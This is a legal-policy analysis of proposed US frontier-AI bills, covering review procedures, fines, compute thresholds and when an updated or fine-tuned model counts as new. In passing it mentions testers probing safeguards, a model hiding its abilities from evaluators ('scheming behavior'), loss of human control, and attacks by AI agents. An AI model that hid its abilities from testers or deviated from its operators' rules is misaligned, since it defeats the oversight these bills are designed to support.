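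### From evaluation to appeal

The government would first have to build the procedure. The Commerce Department would set up an AI Safety Review Office within 180 days of the bill becoming law, led by an Under Secretary who would need Senate confirmation. Section 5(c)(1) would give that official a year to design an evaluation covering only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and to write rubrics for judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A developer would then go through these steps:

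1. The developer runs the evaluation on its model and sends the results to the Under Secretary (section 5(c)(2)).
2. It sends a written notice along with its findings (section 8(d)).
3. The Under Secretary "may" open a review, which must end within 90 days of the date on which the Under Secretary accepted the notice (section 5(d)).
4. If the review finds "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the Under Secretary may prohibit deployment, and must then give the developer an explanation (section 5(e)).
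5. The developer may request a rereview, which the Under Secretary must complete within 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who also has 90 days (section 5(e)).

The sponsors called the evaluation a "take-home test" in *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024). The Under Secretary would review it mainly by applying the rubrics to the developer's own results, and would also check that the developer had followed the rest of the law. The official could demand any other materials that seemed necessary, which might include access to the model.

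The test would measure a model against a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create one of these threats without access to a covered frontier model. This suits a first release better than an update. The result for a new version would show how dangerous it was compared with having no such model, but not how much danger the update had added. Measuring that would involve comparing the results for the two versions, which the bill does not require.

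The 90-day review period starts when the Under Secretary accepts the notice, but the bill sets no deadline for accepting one. It also doesn't specify what happens if a review runs late. A developer that lost the first review, a rereview and an appeal could spend about nine months on them if each took its full 90 days.

The Under Secretary would never issue an approval. The phrase "presumption of approval" does not appear in the bill, although the sponsors advertised it and both the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) and FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* repeated it. The phrase fairly describes the default, since a model is released unless an official reviews it and finds too much risk. But this default also means that no official document would describe the version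 that passed. A licence might have listed a model's safeguards and permitted users, and officials could have compared an update with that list. Under the bill, they would have only what the developer had sent them.

### Release while a review is open

A developer that released a model the day after sending its notice would probably not break any rule in the bill. Section 9(a) forbids anyone to deploy a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited, but no section expressly forbids deploying a model that is still under review.

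Some of the bill's wording does suggest a waiting period. Section 5(d) is headed "Pre-Deployment Review", the review concerns a model that someone is "seeking to deploy", and a power to "prohibit deployment" makes most sense before deployment. FedScoop reported that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window. A court might infer a waiting period, but that would be bold, because developers would then face heavy fines for breaking a rule that Congress had not written down.

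Anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years under section 9(c), the bill's heaviest penalty. Section 9(d) requires the Under Secretary to issue a fine of up to $1,000,000 a day for failing to comply with any provision of the bill or its regulations. Under section 9(b), the Attorney General could also ask a federal court for "appropriate relief". A developer that wrongly decided its update needed no notice would therefore risk fines and a court order, but not prison.

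Without a standstill between notice and release, a duty to send a new notice for each update would be fairly easy to meet. A company that found a gap in its filter could test the repaired version, send the notice and release the repair that night. The Under Secretary must review only prohibited models whose developers ask for a rereview, so an office with an authorised budget of $50 million could leave most small updates unreviewed. The main burden on developers would be running the evaluation each time, which could be trivial if a computer can mark the test but considerable if it takes a team of biologists. However, a developer could release a dangerous update just as quickly as a repair.

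### Whether an updated version is a new model

The duty to evaluate and notify applies to a person seeking to "deploy" a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model", so whether it covers a model update would depend on the definitions of those two terms.

The bill defines a covered model as "a type of artificial intelligence model" that meets three conditions, including the computing threshold. If "type" means a family of models, every version that a company sells under one name might be a single covered model, and one notice would cover them all. The drafters more likely meant simply "a model that", since the conditions describe the training and uses of an individual model. But courts try to give every word some effect, so a developer's lawyers would argue that "type" means a family.

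Another condition is that the model "is accessible to users in the United States". Taken literally, this excludes unreleased models. First releases would then be exempt from a procedure designed for them, while updates to models already on the market would be covered. Nobody can have intended that, and a court would probably read the phrase to include models that are about to become accessible. Still, the problem shows that it is risky to rely heavily on a single phrase in this bill, which no committee ever amended.

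The U.S. Senate text defines a developer as a person who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" a covered model. This wording slightly favors treating a fine-tuned model as the same model, because a person can only fine-tune a covered model that already exists, and nothing in the definition suggests that fine-tuning makes it a different one. However, the definition lists fine-tuning alongside creating a model, which may suggest that each round of fine-tuning produces another model to evaluate.

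The definition matters more for customers. Only a developer can "deploy" a model under the bill, so a business that resells access to someone else's unaltered model doesn't have to run an evaluation. If the business fine-tunes the model for law firms and sells the result, it would apparently have to run an evaluation and submit a notice, even if the fine-tuning cost only a few hundred dollars. The notice requirement is clearer for this business than for the original developer, because the business has never deployed a model before and cannot argue that its notice is already on file.

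The definition of "deploy" uses three verbs, "release", "sell" and "provide access", which support different answers about whether an update counts as deployment. "Release" suggests a single event. "Sell" cannot mean each separate sale, or a company with a million subscribers would owe a million notices, so the drafters must have meant a larger event, presumably the model's first appearance. Both verbs favour the view that an update triggers no new obligations. But "provide access" could cover an update, because a company that runs a model on its own servers provides access for as long as the service lasts, including when it swaps in new weights that have not gone through the evaluation.

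The definition also counts "releasing an open source covered frontier artificial intelligence model" as deployment, so a company that sells access to a model for a year and then posts the weights for download has arguably deployed it a second time. The bill has nothing else in place of the April framework's licence tiers. The Under Secretary could not clear a model for vetted customers only, so a developer could offer a model to 50 laboratories and later to the public without exceeding any permission.

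Under section 5(c)(1)(B), officials must be able to use the evaluation to assess the model's weights and the types of data used to train it. Further training changes the weights and may change the data, so it is easier to argue for a new evaluation after a month of training than after a change to a filter outside the model. As under the April framework, requiring a new evaluation only when the weights or training data change would miss changes to a filter that may have been the reason the model passed.

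A cautious developer might send a notice whenever it was in doubt, since daily fines can add up quickly. But each notice would give the Under Secretary a chance to open a review and prohibit the new version, so a company with a popular product might prefer to defend its reading of "deploy" in court.

### Altering a prohibited model

Suppose the Under Secretary prohibits a model because it gives too much help with growing pathogens, and the developer spends two weeks training it to refuse such questions. If the retrained model still counts as the prohibited model, the developer must get the prohibition lifted through a rereview or an appeal, and anyone who knowingly releases the model before then could go to prison. If it counts as a new model, the prohibition doesn't apply. The developer can run the evaluation, send a new notice and release the model the same day, because the bill requires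 no waiting period after notice. The Under Secretary could review and prohibit that model too, and the developer could then alter it again.

The drafters probably expected the repaired model to count as the same model. Section 5(e)(2) provides for "technical feedback" in the Under Secretary's explanation for a prohibition, and a developer would naturally use that feedback to fix the model before asking for a rereview. The bill describes a rereview as "another review of the covered frontier artificial intelligence model", which suggests that the repaired model is still the same one.

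If a prohibited model is still the same model after two more weeks of training, a developer could argue that a released model is too, and that no notice is due. The definitions apply to the whole bill, so officials would struggle to read "model" broadly after a prohibition and narrowly after a release. They could reply that a rereview is for new evidence about an unaltered model, since section 5(e)(3) only mentions submitting "materials". That reading would preserve the duty to notify, but it would also let a developer escape a prohibition by making a small change to the model.

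Regulations could avoid this problem by keeping the meaning of "model" unchanged and specifying when a developer that changes a model counts as deploying it again. A repaired model would then stay under its prohibition, and a heavily updated one would still need a notice.

Only a developer whose model the Under Secretary has prohibited can ask for a rereview. The bill has no procedure for rereviewing a model that passed, either at the developer's request or on the Under Secretary's initiative.

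### After release

The bill gives officials few ways to act on a model once it is in use, and no stated power to recall one. If a developer began selling a model on day 2 and the Under Secretary prohibited it on day 80, the developer would have to stop only if continuing to run the service counts as an action to "provide access". It plausibly does when the model runs on the developer's servers. If the developer has posted the weights, a prohibition could only stop it from posting them again. A court could perhaps order a withdrawal as "appropriate relief", but the Attorney General would have to persuade the court that the developer had broken one of the bill's requirements.

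The bill would not require developers to report incidents. If a company learned six months after release that someone had used its model to plan a cyberattack, it could keep this to itself, whereas the one-page Blumenthal-Hawley framework at least required a reporting programme. Officials who read about the attack in the news could not open a review themselves, because a review can begin only after a notice or a request for a rereview. An update could lead to a new notice, which would let officials examine the whole model again. A developer would therefore have the most reason to claim that an updated model was still the old one just after problems with the old one had come to light.

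Officials would also set standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Section 5(b)(2)(B) limits these standards to reducing risk "during the development and training" of models. Further training of a released model is still training, so the standards would probably apply to it. They would not apply when a developer connects the model to a laboratory robot or rewrites its system prompt, unless "development" covers work on the product around a model.

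Developers would have to protect a model's weights from theft by following the government's cybersecurity standards under section 8(c), and report on how they were doing so. Nothing suggests that these duties would end at release, and updated weights would need the same protection as the originals. The reports might mention a new version, but they would concern security measures more than what the model can do.

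### The comparison with CFIUS

The sponsors described the procedure as "pre-deployment evaluations similar to CFIUS", the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. This group of government departments, led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Its governing statute starts the review period on "acceptance of written notice", the phrase that the Romney bill uses. The committee has 45 days for a review and usually another 45 for an investigation, for a total of 90 days, the same as in the bill. In both systems, the deal or release goes ahead by default.

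The bill requires every developer of a covered model to send a notice, which makes it stricter than CFIUS review, where notice is voluntary for many deals. It is weaker in most other ways, as the table shows.

| | CFIUS | Romney bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a review | The parties, by sending a notice; the President or the committee without one | The Under Secretary, but only after a developer's notice or request for rereview |
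| While the review is open | The committee may suspend the deal | No stated power to suspend |
| Conditions | The committee may impose conditions and monitor them | The Under Secretary can only prohibit or not prohibit |
| Reopening a finished review | Possible if a party gave false information or seriously broke a condition | No stated power |
| After completion | A court can order the buyer to sell | A court can grant "appropriate relief" |
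| Later changes | Covers new rights for an existing investor that could bring control of the business | No provision |

The bill's lack of conditional approvals is a particular problem for updates. CFIUS can let a purchase proceed on condition that, for example, the buyer keeps certain technology away from its foreign staff, and it can reopen the case if the buyer seriously breaks the agreement and no other remedy is adequate. An Under Secretary with the same power could have cleared a model on condition that its developer kept a biology filter in place and reported any change to it. That would have covered the most worrying updates without anyone having to define when an updated model counts as new. Under the bill, an official who thought a model safe only with its filter would have to either trust the developer to keep it or prohibit the model.

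The statute also covers any arrangement designed to evade review. Such a clause would have covered a developer that retrained a prohibited model just enough to call it new.

The comparison also has a limit that better drafting could not remove. A purchase is usually a single event with a completion date, while a developer may change a model every week. A court can later order a buyer to sell the business, but nobody can take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

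### What regulations could settle

Section 5(f) would require the Under Secretary to issue implementing regulations, and section 8(e) would allow the Secretary to set timelines for the duties in section 8, including the notice. CFIUS has answered similar questions in regulations, which are available on GovInfo and would have been an obvious reference for the Commerce Department.

CFIUS faces a problem similar to that of model updates, because investors often buy more shares in the same business later. Under its regulations, once the committee has cleared a foreign company to take control of a business, that company can buy more of the business without another review. In one example from the regulations, a company gets clearance for a controlling 40 per cent stake and buys the rest three years later, and the second purchase is exempt. In another, a company gets clearance for a 5 per cent stake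 without control, then buys 5 per cent more along with the right to appoint a director, and the second purchase is open to review.

The principle seems to be that a later change needs no new review if the first review already covered something at least as serious. The Under Secretary could sensibly apply the same test to AI. If the original evaluation had measured what a model could do with its refusals removed, as MIRI recommended for models whose weights a developer plans to publish, the developer could later loosen the refusals without a new notice, but training that gave the model new abilities in biology would require one.

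CFIUS also requires parties to promptly report material changes to a deal during a review, and it can reject a short-form filing if the deal has changed materially since they submitted it. It generally ignores minor changes to financial or commercial terms that have no bearing on national security. The Romney bill needs a similar rule, since a developer might alter its model several times in 90 days and the Under Secretary could be judging a version that no longer exists. But the security effects of a week of fine-tuning are harder to judge than those of a contract change, and a developer might need to rerun part of the evaluation to determine them.

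A timing rule could create the standstill that the bill lacks. When a deal requires a filing, the CFIUS regulations make the parties file at least 30 days before completion, though they may complete the deal sooner if the committee finishes its review early. Under section 8(e), the Secretary could require notice 90 days before a first release and perhaps a week before an update. The Under Secretary, who designs the evaluation, could also write a shorter one for small changes.

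Regulations probably could not close some of the gaps. Officials could not easily give themselves the power to recall models or impose conditions, because section 5(e) gives them only the power to prohibit deployment. They could not require the evaluation to test for fraud or bias, which section 5(c)(1)(D) rules out. They could not rewrite the definition of a covered model, since the Secretary may only recommend changes to Congress. Their power to require incident reports could be argued either way. Section 5(a) lets the Under Secretary set up procedures for reporting on the bill's existing requirements, which do not include telling the government about an attack.

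Even a rule on updates would have a weaker statutory basis than its CFIUS counterpart. The CFIUS statute expressly lets the committee review changes in an investor's rights, so the regulations only had to specify which changes qualify. The Under Secretary would have to base the whole rule on the word "deploy", and a developer could challenge the rule in court.

### The end of the bill

The bill went no further than introduction, the only action listed in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*. It lapsed with the 118th Congress on 3 January 2025, the day Romney left the Senate. The sponsors can hardly have expected it to pass. According to the Office of Senator Hassan, Romney hoped the bill would be "a starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming administration. The Center for AI Policy acknowledged that it had come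 too late to pass but called it a blueprint for 2025.

The Trump administration later considered a similar waiting period. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on government access to certain frontier models before release. Earlier drafts had set the access period at 90 days, but the final order cut it to 30 and expressly rejected mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. By September 2026 the Senate was again discussing the power to prohibit a release, and negotiators wanted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

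## September 2025: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Two years after proposing licences, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that did not require them. The Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and let officials demand nearly any technical information about a frontier model, but it would not give anyone the power to approve or prohibit one. A developer could therefore release an updated model without renewing any approval, as long as it was meeting its duties to the programme. It is unclear how much those duties include.

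### The duties and the ban on deployment

Section 4(a) requires developers of "advanced" AI systems, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to "participate in the program" and to give the Secretary of Energy, "on request", the materials needed to run it. Section 4(b) forbids anyone to deploy such a system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)". The fine for breaking either rule is at least $1,000,000 a day, which was the maximum in the Romney bill. The bill does not specify who would impose the fine or how a developer could contest it.

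The programme would "offer" standardised, classified testing to estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Its testers would try to get around a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those they expect from real attackers. Where feasible, outside experts would run their own assessments. Each participant would receive a formal report on the risks, and the department would recommend ways to contain or reduce them. But the bill sets no score that a model must reach, and no official would decide whether the developer may release it.

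If testers found that a model hid its abilities from them ("scheming behavior" in the bill), they would report this and recommend precautions, but the developer could release the model the next day without breaking any rule about test results. Under the Romney bill, an official could have prohibited a model's release after finding too great a risk that it would help with biological weapons. The Risk Evaluation Act covers a much wider range of dangers, including loss of human control, threats to infrastructure and harm to labour markets, but officials could only report on them and give advice.

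The lack of a pass mark makes more sense given the bill's stated purpose, which is to supply Congress with evidence for later regulation. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley said the testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks".

### Accounts of the bill as an approval scheme

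The bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before reaching consumers, and the government would not clear any products, but some press coverage described a much stricter bill. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a model could not reach consumers until it met "required safety criteria", and the daily fines would apply to products operating "without government clearance". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* also referred to "pre-market approvals", although most of the article describes compulsory testing.

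Compulsory testing before release is a more defensible reading. It also appears in a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that welcomed the bill (MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post by a member of MIRI's governance team, described a narrower duty to disclose information before deployment. Like the summary from Hawley's office, this description slightly overstates the duty, which covers only information the Secretary requests.

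Several summaries also replaced the bill's "unless" with "until", which matters for updates. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), which drew on a memo about the bill, reported that developers "could not deploy until complying with its requirements". FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* said that systems would be "sidelined" until the developer had demonstrated compliance. "Until" suggests a requirement that each model meets once, whereas the bill's phrase, "unless that person is in compliance", sets a continuing condition on the developer rather than the model.

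A developer in good standing could therefore release an updated model without any further step, unless participation itself requires one. A developer not in good standing could not release anything the bill covers, so a company that refused to hand over the training data for its coding model would break the law by releasing a new version of its chatbot, even if that version fixed a dangerous fault. In this way the bill resembles the company licence that the sponsors may have had in mind in 2023, although developers would not have to apply for it.

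### What participation requires

The bill does not define "participate". It might only require a developer to enrol and answer requests, leaving it free to turn down the tests. The word "offer" supports this reading, since people can normally decline an offer. However, the duty to participate is separate from the duty to hand over materials, and courts try to avoid readings that make a clause redundant. Testing is the most obvious extra requirement that participation would add. The programme must also give "participating entities" a report based on "testing outcomes", which implies that participants' models are tested. So the accounts that describe testing as compulsory are probably right that a developer could not refuse every test.

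The bill is less clear on whether testing one version would cover the next. Suppose the department tests a company's main model in March, and the company releases a retrained version in June. The phrase "participating entities" suggests that it is the company that participates, in which case it would still be participating in June. But the tests are meant to measure the risks of "a given advanced AI system". If every system has to be tested, and the June version counts as another system, the company would have to submit it too.

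The March results could become outdated even if the company changed nothing. Testers must keep up with the methods people use to get around safeguards, and those methods improve. A filter that withstood every attack in March might fail in June. The bill has no schedule for retesting a model.

The bill also does not specify whether testing must finish before release. The sponsors may well have expected it to, because a ban on deployment would achieve little if a developer could enrol, release its model and wait months for the first test. But the bill sets no deadline for the tests or the report, so if developers had to wait for them, the department could keep a product off the market indefinitely just by working slowly. Congress would normally state such a power openly and limit it, as the Romney bill did with its 90-day limit on reviews. Delays would also be likely because the bill provides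 no new funding, as Coyle (2025) pointed out in *Review*, a commentary on the bill.

A wait of several months might be tolerable for a first release. It would be much harder to accept for a model that changes every week, and it would delay repairs too. This is a good reason to doubt that a court would combine the strictest answers to both questions and require finished tests for each version.

The department could try to settle these points in the terms of participation, for instance by requiring developers to submit large updates before release but not to wait for the results. The bill has no general rulemaking clause, though, so developers could challenge the department's authority to do so. Coyle considered the duty to provide information, backed by fines, "a de facto regulatory scheme", and noted that nothing in the bill prohibits the department from regulating. But an agency needs authority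 from Congress to make binding rules, and the lack of a prohibition does not provide that authority.

The duties also have no start date of their own, so they would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, but the department would have 90 days to create the programme. Read literally, the bill would stop anyone from releasing a frontier model in the meantime, because nobody could participate in a programme that did not exist. A court would more likely treat the duty as starting when the programme opened. The bill has no exemption for models already on the market, so their developers would have to participate too, and updates to those models would get no special treatment.

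### Requests for information about a new version

The Secretary's power to request materials is the bill's best tool for handling updates, because officials could use it both before and after a model's release.

The Secretary may request the system's code, training data, weights and "the interface engine or other implementation". "Interface engine" may be a mistake for "inference engine", the software that runs a model, since it is not a standard term. "Other implementation" is broad enough to cover much of the product around the model, including its system prompt, filters and tools. If a developer loosened the filter that had blocked virologists' questions, the Secretary could probably ask for the old and new filters even though the weights had not changed.

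In its post, MIRI regretted that developers would not have to disclose anything before they start training a model or use it internally. Officials could still ask for information at those stages. The definition of a developer includes a person who takes "steps to initiate a training run", so the duties can begin early. A company might object that an advanced system is one that "was trained" above the threshold and that its new model is only half finished. This objection is weaker for an update, because the earlier version has already been trained and officials could ask what the company was doing to it.

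The power's main weakness is that officials would need to know what to ask for. They would hear about a new flagship model from the news, but they might never hear about a changed filter. One solution would be a standing request from the Secretary for every developer to send details of each new version a week before its release. This would give the department a notification rule for updates, although Congress had not written one. The words "on request" do not rule out a standing request, and a developer that ignored it would lose its right to deploy.

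Developers could argue that such a request went too far, because the materials must be "necessary to carry out the program". That argument would be fairly strong against a demand to see every edited system prompt but weak against a demand for new weights, since the department cannot test a version it does not have. If the department had the weights, its testers could also examine the new version themselves, so the dispute about what participation requires would matter less.

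A request could also delay a release, although the bill gives officials no express power to delay one. If the Secretary asked for a new version's training data the day before its launch, the developer might not be able to deliver it in time, and the bill does not specify how long a developer has to respond. A cautious company would postpone the launch to avoid a fine of at least $1 million a day. Once it had delivered the data, it could launch even if the data alarmed officials, unless they asked for something else.

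The Secretary could reasonably use the same power to ask for a company's records of adverse incidents, because the programme is supposed to estimate how likely such incidents are. The bill defines these incidents at length but would not require developers to report them unprompted, even when an update caused one. Biometric Update quoted Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who warned that testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough" and also wanted a system for reporting harmful events.

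Senator Marsha Blackburn included the same programme in a much larger draft bill in March 2026, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. In response, *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued that giving the government model weights would create another place from which to steal them. It noted that hackers had broken into the Department of Energy's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. In July 2025, foreign hackers also breached a site that makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

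This is a serious objection to collecting weights at all, but a weaker objection to collecting them again after an update. If the department already holds the March version, a thief gains little more from a June version that differs only in tone. The added danger is greatest when an update makes the model much more capable, which is also when officials have the most reason to test it. They could reduce the risk by leaving weights out of a request, since the bill says only that a request "may" include them.

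The think tank also objected to making the transfer a condition of release. It preferred voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that already works with developers. A developer could then choose which updates to submit, so the government would probably see fewer of the versions the developer was worried about.

### "A particular model, program, or tool"

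Section 3(4) defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool" within the field of AI. The word "particular" suggests that each version is a separate system, since a retrained model has different weights and may behave differently. The testing provision fits this reading because it would collect data on "a given" system, and results for one set of weights may not hold for another. The Romney bill's wording, "a type of" AI model, had suggested that a new version was not a separate model.

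The drafters may have meant much less by "particular". The word could simply distinguish one product from AI in general, as when people speak of a particular car and still call it the same car after replacing the engine. Another definition supports this reading, since it refers to a person who "substantially modifies an advanced artificial intelligence system", which implies that the system exists before the modification and perhaps survives it. But that person could equally be the developer of a new system created by the modification.

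Whether a retrained model counts as a new system matters less under this Act than it would under a licence for each model, where it would decide whether the developer needed a new licence. If the model is a new system, releasing it is a new deployment, but the Act bans deployment only by developers that don't comply, so a compliant developer may deploy as many systems as it likes. The definition would matter mainly if participation turned out to mean putting every system through the tests.

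The words "program, or tool" might make a product a system in its own right. For example, a developer might build an unchanged model into an agent that works for hours on a customer's computer. The agent is a program, and it could cause incidents that the model alone could not. If it counted as a separate system, it might need its own tests. But an advanced system must have been "trained" above the threshold, and developers train models, not the software around them. A developer would argue that the agent is only a new way to use a system the department has already tested. The Secretary could still ask about the agent as an "implementation" of the model.

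### "Substantially modifies"

Section 3(7) defines a "covered" developer as a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use. The words "substantially modifies" add no duties for the company that created the model, because that company is already a developer and modifying the model does not restart any duty.

The phrase also matters for companies that modify another firm's model. A software firm that downloaded a frontier model with public weights, retrained it heavily on medical records and sold it to hospitals would have to participate in the programme and answer the Secretary's requests. If the firm only changed the model's tone, that modification would probably not make it a developer, whereas any fine-tuning would have been enough under the Romney bill. The word "owns" complicates this, because a firm that has downloaded a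 model might be said to own a copy. The word more likely refers to owning the rights to the model, since otherwise thousands of ordinary users would have to participate.

A firm that becomes a developer in this way might be unable to comply fully. It would have the weights of the downloaded model but not the original training data. If it had fine-tuned the model through the original developer's online service, it might not have the weights either. The Secretary could ask only for what the firm had, such as its medical records and a description of the retraining. But the bill has no exception for materials that a developer cannot obtain, and the minimum fine is the same for a small firm as for the largest AI companies.

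The bill also gives no way to measure whether a modification is substantial. The amount of computing used would be easy to check, but MIRI had already warned in its comments on the Romney framework that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. The effect on risk would be a better measure. A modification could count as substantial if it made any of the adverse incidents listed in the bill noticeably more likely.

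That list is very broad, though. It includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", and loss of control covers any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Almost any gain in ability could affect jobs, and almost any retraining could change how well a model follows rules. A firm that modified a model would often have to test it to find out whether the firm counted as a developer and so had to take part in testing.

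### The plan for a permanent framework

The bill leaves the decision about approving models to a later Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight of advanced AI. Section 5(c)(2) requires the plan to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements" based on the test results. The sponsors had proposed licensing themselves in 2023, but under this bill the department would recommend it to Congress.

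The bill does not tell the Secretary to address updates, though any serious licensing plan would have to. The nearest instruction is to propose "adaptive governance strategies" that account for improvements in AI. Like the reviews that the Romney framework's sponsors promised, these strategies are mainly meant to keep the rules current.

The plan would also have to include proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud services. This monitoring would cover the computing, not the models themselves after release. Like the hardware reports in the Romney framework, it might reveal a month of retraining but not a new system prompt.

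The testing programme could still produce useful evidence about updates. Because its tests would be standardised, officials could compare successive versions of the same model and see which kinds of change made it more dangerous. They might find, for example, that new tools mattered more than an extra month of training. A future law could then require new tests for the changes that had proved risky and only a notice for the others. To make these comparisons, the department would have to request several versions of each model. If it took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have only about nine months of testing before the first plan was due.

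The Secretary would revise the plan every year with new evidence, but the bill's own rules would continue to apply until Congress passed another law adopting the plan's recommendations. The programme would end seven years after the bill became law unless Congress renewed it. The bill does not expressly end the duty to participate or the ban on deployment at the same time, but a court would presumably not enforce a duty to participate in a closed programme.

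### The push for a vote

The sponsors requested a vote in September 2026 after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had spoken publicly about the dangers of the companies' products. In their letter to congressional leaders, which Solender quoted, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that the recent attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they added. Their bill would let the government run its own evaluations, but the companies would still decide what to do about the results.

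Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators from both parties expected none of the pending AI bills to move. One of them, Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections, and President Trump had dismissed the urgency of federal regulation.

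Hawley then put more effort into other proposals. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he promoted a forthcoming bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In November, after Republicans lost their Senate majority in the midterms, he urged them to legislate before the new Congress took over. His plans included a moratorium on data centres, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

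As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the Commerce Committee had voted on the Risk Evaluation Act. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, an entry in a bill tracker, listed the bill's referral to the committee on the day of its introduction as the latest action. When Blackburn became a cosponsor, Chemical Facility Security News wrote that her position as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered in committee, but warned that opposition from the AI industry could stop it. If the bill lapses in January, the sponsors could reintroduce it in a Senate where Blumenthal's party holds the majority, and they could add a rule on updates.

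## Whether an updated model counts: the training-compute threshold

The Romney framework and both bills cover a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An update to a model below this threshold would create no duties, however much it changed what the model could do, unless it brought the model above the threshold. Whether an update can do that depends on whether officials add the operations used to train earlier versions to those used for the latest one.

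The Romney bill would make owners report any data centre that can perform 10^20 operations a second. A centre at that threshold would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, and longer in practice.

### The wording of the line

The figure comes from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which required developers to report to the Commerce Department on models above that threshold. Hawley and Blumenthal used the same figure in September 2025, eight months after President Trump revoked the order.

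The framework has the loosest wording of the three. The version from Senator Reed's office defines frontier models as those "trained on an enormous amount of computing power", meaning more than 10^26 operations, but it is unclear whether that amount covers one training run or all of them. The framework also covers only models "developed in the future". A developer that trained an existing model further after Congress had acted could argue that the model was still an old one.

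The Romney bill defines a covered model as one trained with "a total quantity of compute power" above the threshold. The word "total" is the best evidence in any of the texts that the drafters wanted to add up the compute from separate training runs, although they might have meant only the total for a single run spread across several data centres.

The Risk Evaluation Act omits "total" and refers to a system "trained using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, which is almost exactly the executive order's wording. The omission is only weak evidence against adding up compute across training runs, because different senators sponsored the two bills and the Act's wording probably just comes from the order.

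The U.S. Senate text of that Act also defines computing power to include the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models. A chatbot could not cross the threshold just by answering questions, because the definition of an advanced system counts only computing power used to train it. But the broad definition of computing power could matter for reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt tasks and then adjusts its weights according to the results. Much of the computing goes into running the model to produce the attempts, and the broad definition makes it harder for a developer to claim that this part was not training.

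The Blumenthal-Hawley framework sets no numerical threshold and gives only GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold in the later texts. By that estimate, the senators' 2025 bill would not have covered GPT-4, their 2023 example.

### Three hypothetical updates

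Suppose a developer uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The model was already above the threshold, and the update raises its total to 3.01 × 10^26. The developer would have a weak argument for calling the result a new model trained with only 10^24 operations, because the new weights still depend on the original run. Both bills also treat some people who alter a covered model as developers, which would make little sense if altering a model removed it from coverage. The threshold determines only that the updated model is covered. Whether the developer must give notice or test the model again depends on terms discussed in earlier sections, such as "deploy" and "participate".

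**Case B: an update that crosses the threshold.** A developer releases a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, then trains it further with another 4 × 10^25. Neither run reaches the threshold, but their sum, 1.1 × 10^26, does. The word "total" in the Romney bill makes it fairly clear that the updated model is covered. Adding the runs is also the more natural reading of the Risk Evaluation Act and the Romney framework, since both runs produced the finished model, but a developer would have more room to dispute it.

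If the compute from the runs is added together, this is one of the few updates for which the texts give a reasonably clear answer. The developer cannot argue that it has already completed the procedure for this model, because the earlier version was exempt. It would need a licence under the Romney framework, and an evaluation and notice under the Romney bill. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, it would have to join the testing programme if it had not already done so for another model.

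**Case C: a stronger successor that takes less training.** The developer of the 3 × 10^26 model in Case A replaces it with a more capable model trained from scratch with 5 × 10^25 operations. The successor has no earlier training to add to that total, so it falls outside all three texts. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would probably cover it, because a model stronger than GPT-4 is presumably "sophisticated" too.

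The developer in Case C would still have duties under the Risk Evaluation Act if it owned the older model. But the ban on deployment applies only to advanced systems, so the developer could release the successor even if it refused to cooperate with the programme. The Secretary of Energy might try to request information about the successor as "necessary to carry out the program", though the materials the bill lists all concern advanced systems.

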